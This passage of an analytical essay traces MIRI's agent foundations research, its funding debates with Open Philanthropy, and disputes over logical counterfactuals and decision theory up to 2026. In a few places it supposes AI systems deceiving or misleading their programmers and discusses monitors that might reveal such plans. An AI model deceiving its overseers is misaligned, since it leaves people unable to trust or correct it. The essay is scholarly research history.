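Dewey gave about a 25% chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems. Based on this and the lack of advocates, he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI became possible, if they had done relatively little other alignment research. He was about 75% confident that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, was more promising. He lowered the 20% to about 10% to account for that research, and thought the lower figure should guide funding.

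If HRAD could help only when the alternatives were less promising, and the two questions were independent, Dewey's estimate would be 20% × 25%, or 5%. His 10% leaves some room for HRAD to help alongside a better approach. These figures all assume that HRAD matures, so the chance that MIRI would finish the theory and that it would then prove useful must be lower.

Dewey was still "excited to support at least some HRAD work" at a 10% chance, because few others would fund or do it if MIRI stopped, and MIRI could use the money immediately. He respected MIRI's researchers too much to give their view a probability as low as 1%. But HRAD attracted few AI researchers, and he thought most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants came from bringing people into the field. He concluded that MIRI was already about the right size to show whether he was wrong, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

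### Small mistakes and the counterfactuals example

Soares accepted Dewey's summary of the case with one main change. He did not expect every small flaw to cause a catastrophe. He thought some choices that look minor early in a design make the system extremely hard to align later, and he compared them to a decision about the C programming language in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. Programs that lose track of the end can overwrite other data, and decades later this was still a major source of security holes. Soares thought a team with a seriously flawed design would most likely find that its AI didn't work, or would see that it was clearly misaligned but be unable to fix it in time.

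The comparison explains how a foundational choice can matter, but it also supports Dewey's view. Engineers learned about C's problem from programs that failed, and Dewey expected researchers to discover any need for HRAD in the same way. Soares therefore also has to argue that with advanced AI the lesson would come too late.

Soares explained that MIRI did not study logical uncertainty with a particular failure in mind, but added that it often thought about failures that were easy to foresee. This confused Dewey, who asked for one or two that some HRAD topic addressed. Soares answered that MIRI expected many predictable failures, such as an AI misleading its programmers, but that research problems and failures rarely matched one to one. For example, he said that a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning would help people understand the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems,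 and that this would improve people's chances of dealing with deception, unstable goals and other problems. Dewey wrote that he would think more before responding.

The example is one of MIRI's most direct statements of how counterfactuals bear on safety, and it shows how many steps the argument takes to connect them. Each step is plausible, but the argument, like Taylor's five steps, would apply equally well to almost any other gap in the theory of reasoning.

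### The 2017 renewal

A few months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support for MIRI with a grant of $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the yearly $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

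Two things had changed. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had given Open Philanthropy a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously been unable to find anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic. It had also made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It was still sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it was more confident that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. The new evidence again concerned logical uncertainty and did not answer Dewey's objections about real AI systems. Open Philanthropy's further grant of $7.7 million in 2020 was also for general support, so it did not single out agent foundations.

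### Whether a precise theory is possible

Other critics doubted that the theory MIRI wanted could exist. Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be "messy", which Rice and Manheim read as a rejection of any precise theory of rationality. Commenting on MIRI's work on logic, one of the 2016 reviewers had similarly predicted that real agents would reason by heuristics and use proofs only where they helped. Soares replied that heuristics which approximate something unworkable probably won't work well either, and that the paradoxes of self-reference can also arise in systems not built on logic. His first point is a good reason to check an ideal that engineers intend to approximate, but it has less force for a learned system whose heuristics approximate no ideal that anyone has written down.

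Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, offered a more exact version of the doubt. It appears as an argument from three premises in Rice's *Something like realism about rationality*, and in outline it runs:

1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels of abstraction above it.
2. Real AGI systems are at least two levels above MIRI's theories.
3. MIRI's theories will always be relatively imprecise.

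Rice and Manheim use economics to illustrate the idea of levels. A theory of individual preferences can support a theory of markets, which can support a theory of the whole economy and eventually an account of inflation. Each level relies on the one below, so the bottom level has to be precise. Shah accepted that an imprecise theory of rationality might allow some interesting statements about AI systems, but he expected there to be few.

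One answer challenged the third premise by arguing that a mathematical theory of agents that are part of their environment might come with error bounds, which would let other researchers build on it safely. Shah agreed that bounds would help but doubted they would be tight enough to be useful, since theories of how deep learning generalizes gave tight bounds only in special cases. Someone who wants only deconfusion can reject the first premise, but would then need to explain how a clearer concept would change what AI developers do. Dewey had asked for this same explanation, which is missing for logical counterfactuals.

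In 2018 Richard Ngo, also a safety researcher, coined the term "realism about rationality" for the outlook he thought lay behind MIRI's work. On this view, intelligence is more like momentum, which has a simple and exact definition, than like biological fitness, which depends on countless details of an organism and its surroundings. Ngo was sceptical of it. Defenders of the theory replied that evolutionary theory is enormously useful even though applying it to real organisms is messy and requires much more evidence. Demski said he would value MIRI-style research about as much even if he firmly rejected realism. Ngo later endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He also objected, on grounds that do not depend on realism, that safety research based on machine learning clears up muddled concepts too, so a need for deconfusion does not by itself favour HRAD.

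Christiano and Shah doubted that the theory would be precise enough to help with real systems, whereas Dai feared that it might make them more powerful. Rice and Manheim explain that the research could do harm by bringing advanced AI sooner, which leaves less time for alignment, or by advancing capabilities more than alignment. Soares and Fallenstein had expected the builders of aligned systems to benefit most, but they offered no measurement of this. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the previous decade, through a "pragmatic" style of work that helped the three leading AGI companies. If Ngo is right, Dai's worry applies at least as strongly to that work as to decision theory, which makes the comparison with other safety research less favourable to the critics.

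## MIRI's change of priorities and what became of the question, 2016 to 2026

MIRI began to diversify its research in May 2016, the same year that Open Philanthropy reviewed its theoretical work. Half of its team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) began studying what would happen if techniques like those then used in machine learning led to AGI. MIRI (2016) explained that recent progress in deep learning suggested that relatively simple methods could be very powerful and general.

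The new agenda listed eight problems, none of them about counterfactuals. One was how to train a system to report on its actions well enough for a person to judge them. Another was how to build a classifier that notices when its training data leave a case undecided. If every training photograph with a tank is cloudy and every one without a tank is sunny, the classifier should ask about a tank in sunshine. MIRI expected these problems to suit collaboration with machine learning researchers better than its work on logical uncertainty or game theory. It continued the older agenda alongside the new one, and in August MIRI (2016) named Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen among the people working on the older agenda.

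MIRI then moved further from theory. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that its senior staff had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive soon than they had previously thought. *2017 in review* (2018) describes how MIRI took on projects that year that relied much more on programming and experiment, and began recruiting more engineers. These projects were its main focus until 2020. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was judging the engineering projects, not the work on logical counterfactuals.

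MIRI started scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it turned to policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) said the reason was that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. It announced the new strategy in January 2024. Harlan Stewart, who had just joined its communications team, summarised the change as growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hope that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development. One MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term.

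### The agent foundations team leaves

In mid-2024 MIRI announced in its newsletter that it and the agent foundations team would be "parting ways" at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group with restricted funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The two descriptions are compatible, but the newsletter's wording makes a decision by MIRI's leaders sound mutual. When he wrote this, Demski had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding.

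MIRI's stated reason for changing its priorities was a lack of time. It did not say that its 2014 argument was wrong, and its new policy relies on part of that argument. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better, which makes sense only if building it without that understanding is dangerous. But the case for a halt doesn't depend on whether decision theory is what people need to understand.

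Time can't have been the whole explanation, though, because MIRI's leaders also thought this research was a worse bet than other things they could support. When a newsletter reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not fund the research the pause was for, Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular. He considered the team's existence a net positive. Soares and Yudkowsky were also pessimistic about technical work in general, because they thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

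Demski, one of MIRI's leading theorists, planned to continue his research. His main programme was to work out when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, which he saw as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. He still thought that confusion about basic concepts was holding AI safety back, though his example was human values, not counterfactuals. Looking back on MIRI's secretive research, he wrote that there was always an idea that a good enough result would make something happen, "although what exactly was unclear, at least to me." Seven years earlier, Dewey had similarly asked MIRI how its theory would be applied to a real system.

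By late 2025 MIRI was spending about $7.1 million a year, mostly on communications and governance, with "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a prospective donor asked which past projects had succeeded. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This claim is about influence on how people think, which fits the deconfusion argument. Sabien named no AI system that the ideas had made safer. Sabien thought the later research push was also the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. By May 2026 MIRI was also running a commentary on AI news, introduced in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction.

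### Counterfactuals or conditional probabilities

MIRI's researchers never agreed on what kind of theory they were looking for. In 2021 Garrabrant and Demski discussed this with Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, and Bensinger published the conversation as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). Garrabrant sorted decision theories by three questions:

1. Does the agent think of itself as one physical object, or as an algorithm that may be running in several places?
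2. Does it compare options using counterfactuals, as CDT does, or using conditional probabilities, as EDT does?
3. Does it use everything it has observed, or does it follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything? The second approach is called updateless.

Demski said almost everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed on the first question and would treat similar agents as choosing together. He called the other two "live debates". The second matters most here because if conditional probabilities are enough, nobody needs a separate theory of logical counterfactuals.

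Garrabrant thought EDT was "obviously philosophically correct", in the way that Bayesian probability is. He found CDT uglier, and it gave the same answers in ideal conditions. But an agent inside the world is never in ideal conditions, and he thought CDT's structure was better for getting the right answer from flawed beliefs. He was also drawn to the view that updateless EDT is right for an ideal reasoner, while an agent that wrongly treats itself as ideal can cause a catastrophe. Demski expected this paradox to disappear once people had a concept of rationality that yielded sound advice for limited agents. Garrabrant hoped that newer mathematical frameworks would remove the need to choose between counterfactuals and conditionals.

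Demski also thought the two approaches differ less often than people suppose, because an agent can learn from experience how a predictor responds. If the predictor knows the agent's next action better than the agent does, either kind of agent will learn to act as though its choice controls the prediction, and otherwise as though it doesn't. He granted that this requires contentious assumptions about how a CDT agent learns about causes. To separate the approaches, he used Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which an agent decides not to cross a bridge through reasoning much like that in the five-and-ten problem. He said EDT fails on this puzzle, while theories of MIRI's kind often succeed.

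According to Soares, Wei Dai favoured conditional probabilities and did not endorse using causal graphs to suppose that an algorithm has a particular output. Dai wanted a method that would condition on the output while the agent is still logically uncertain about it, which would keep EDT's formula from becoming 0/0. Soares recalled this disagreement as one reason Dai declined to be a co-author of MIRI's paper on functional decision theory (FDT), MIRI's later name for this family of theories. Dai's method would still have to avoid the mistake of the agent that pays to be reset after a good choice because, like that agent, it treats the action as evidence.

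The 2014 papers had left open how far a change in the agent's output should spread. Beckstead raised this problem by asking how to estimate the number of extra votes a candidate gets when one person decides to vote for them. Demski proposed asking how strongly that person's decision correlates with other people's, and then how strongly it would correlate if the voter ignored some of what they know. Ignoring information usually makes the correlation much larger. Demski called this step "ad-hoc", and the method gives no definite number without a rule for what to ignore. In practice, he thought voters should usually count only their own vote, because few people decide whether to vote by thinking about decision theory.

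### Doing without impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor, who had set out MIRI's case in five steps in 2017, later argued that researchers should drop logical counterfactuals. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. If the robot still believes it could have taken action Y, that belief seems to require a possible world in which A outputs Y, and no such world is logically coherent. Taylor thought nobody could give a full account of such worlds, because anyone who reasons about them for long enough reaches a contradiction.

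Her first alternative is that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from taking X or Y. Once it knows what it will do, the question no longer applies. Proof-based UDT works in roughly this way. But whether an action was a good choice then depends on who is judging it, since an observer with more computing power may already know what the robot will do. This makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decisions, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check an AI from outside. The approach is also still vulnerable to the empty proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

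Taylor preferred her second alternative, in which a different choice implies different source code. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been B, and it would have seen B when it looked. This world is coherent, but the robot's observation of its code depends on its whole policy, including actions it hasn't taken yet. Taylor therefore had to give up the usual assumption that an agent's observations depend only on its earlier actions. She also accepted that nothing determines which other code the robot would have had.

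A commenter objected with the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, which always yields 10, and going right, which yields 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a world in which its code goes right despite everything it has learned. That world may be very unlike the real one, and going right might yield 100 there, so the agent could keep going right in the real world, where it is the worse choice. Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require something even stranger, namely that a program built to find the best option picks right when left is obviously better. She thought it more natural to infer that the program was never a pure optimizer.

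The commenter found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail. The objection is a version of the cosmic-ray problem, in which an unusual action is mainly evidence about the agent itself, and Taylor expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT. She did not claim to have a finished theory. She argued that policy-dependent code faces no known barrier in principle, whereas logical counterfactuals run into contradiction. Her argument gives theorists a reason to change direction, but it does not yet give them a procedure to use.

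### Commitment without a theory of counterfactuals

Two posts from July 2026 tried to make MIRI's style of decision theory easier to accept. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) starts from a point both sides accept, that someone who may face a blackmailer with good foresight should commit in advance to refusing. Schmied suggests making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who keeps it will act as FDT recommends without needing to believe they can affect the past.

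Schmied applies this to a scenario adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. A predictor offers two transparent boxes. The right one contains a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, and the left one contains a real bomb only if the predictor foresaw that the person would choose right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. Committing to the right box makes hours of cleaning almost certain, while committing to the left carries only a tiny risk of death, so someone who accepts that risk should commit to the left. If they then see a bomb in the left box, the commitment requires them to take that box anyway. FDT recommends the same choice, but Schmied explains it differently.

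The reframing does not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals. Schmied treats it as a separate issue and notes that people still need the correct counterfactuals to decide what to commit to when they face an agent that is similar but not identical to them. Commitment also works better for people than for some AI systems. Schmied argues that nobody has been predicting people accurately enough for their choices before the commitment to matter. But an AI's source code can be available from the start, and the blackmailer in the retro blackmail problem exploits this.

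The second post, Schmied's *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), takes up this case, in which an AI faces blackmail the moment it comes into existence, before it can commit to anything. Schmied argues that FDT's advice to refuse then makes sense only if one also makes some claim about what is real. The claim might be that the AI is choosing for other branches of reality, that it is making its present situation impossible, or that it is an abstract computation that determines physical events.

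Dai replied that even this would not be enough for logical counterfactuals. Someone who ignores their observations can suppose that all possible worlds exist, he argued, but it "seemingly makes no sense" to suppose that impossible worlds do. He had once expected fairly rapid progress in decision theory but now described it as "significantly stalled".

Another participant argued that a working AI would need the details, because without a test of whether two different programs are similar enough to count as making the same decision, FDT would reliably cooperate only with exact copies of itself. The respondent doubted that anyone would program an AI with a decision theory at all, and predicted that superintelligence would reason in the informal, limited way that people do. This is close to Dewey's forecast that HRAD would not fit learned systems.

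### Opaque reasoning in trained models

Taylor predicted in 2017 that ordinary AI development would put the important reasoning in parts of a system that its designers do not understand. Much of that has come true. The people arguing over MIRI's case in the fundraiser discussion agreed that developers now train AI systems rather than craft them by hand.

They disagreed about what goals such systems would have. Taylor had expected the goals to be more or less arbitrary. One commenter quoted Clara Collier's review of Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier points out that the most capable models learn from human writing, which carries human values. Sabien answered that alignment would be hard even if people built the machine from parts they thoroughly understood, and that training a system instead gives even less reason for confidence.

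People might manage the problem of opaque reasoning without the theory. A monitor that revealed a model's plan to deceive its users would be useful even if no one had defined the best available action. A definition is needed to judge whether the model has reasoned correctly. Suppose a monitor showed that a model cooperated because it expected its copy to do the same. A defender of CDT would call that reasoning a mistake, a supporter of UDT would call it sound, and the monitor's output would not settle which of them was right.

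Experiments on how models choose would have the same limit. In the copy game described earlier, if the opponent matches the model's choice with probability q, cooperating yields 2q on average and defecting yields 3 − 2q. A selfish agent that treats the match as depending on its own choice should start to cooperate once q exceeds 75%, while one that follows CDT should defect whatever q is. Varying q would reveal more than a single game against an exact copy, in which a model might cooperate only because its training text praised cooperation. But even a clean switch at 75% would only show which rule the model had learned, and the question of whether that rule was correct would remain open.

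Good choices in such games would not refute MIRI's safety argument either, because Soares had always expected people to build capable reasoners without understanding them. They would, however, count against the narrower worry that an AI would be stuck with a decision procedure that loses to blackmailers. To support the theory, someone would have to trace a harmful failure to the way a model evaluates actions it will not take, and show that a better account of counterfactuals would have helped prevent it.
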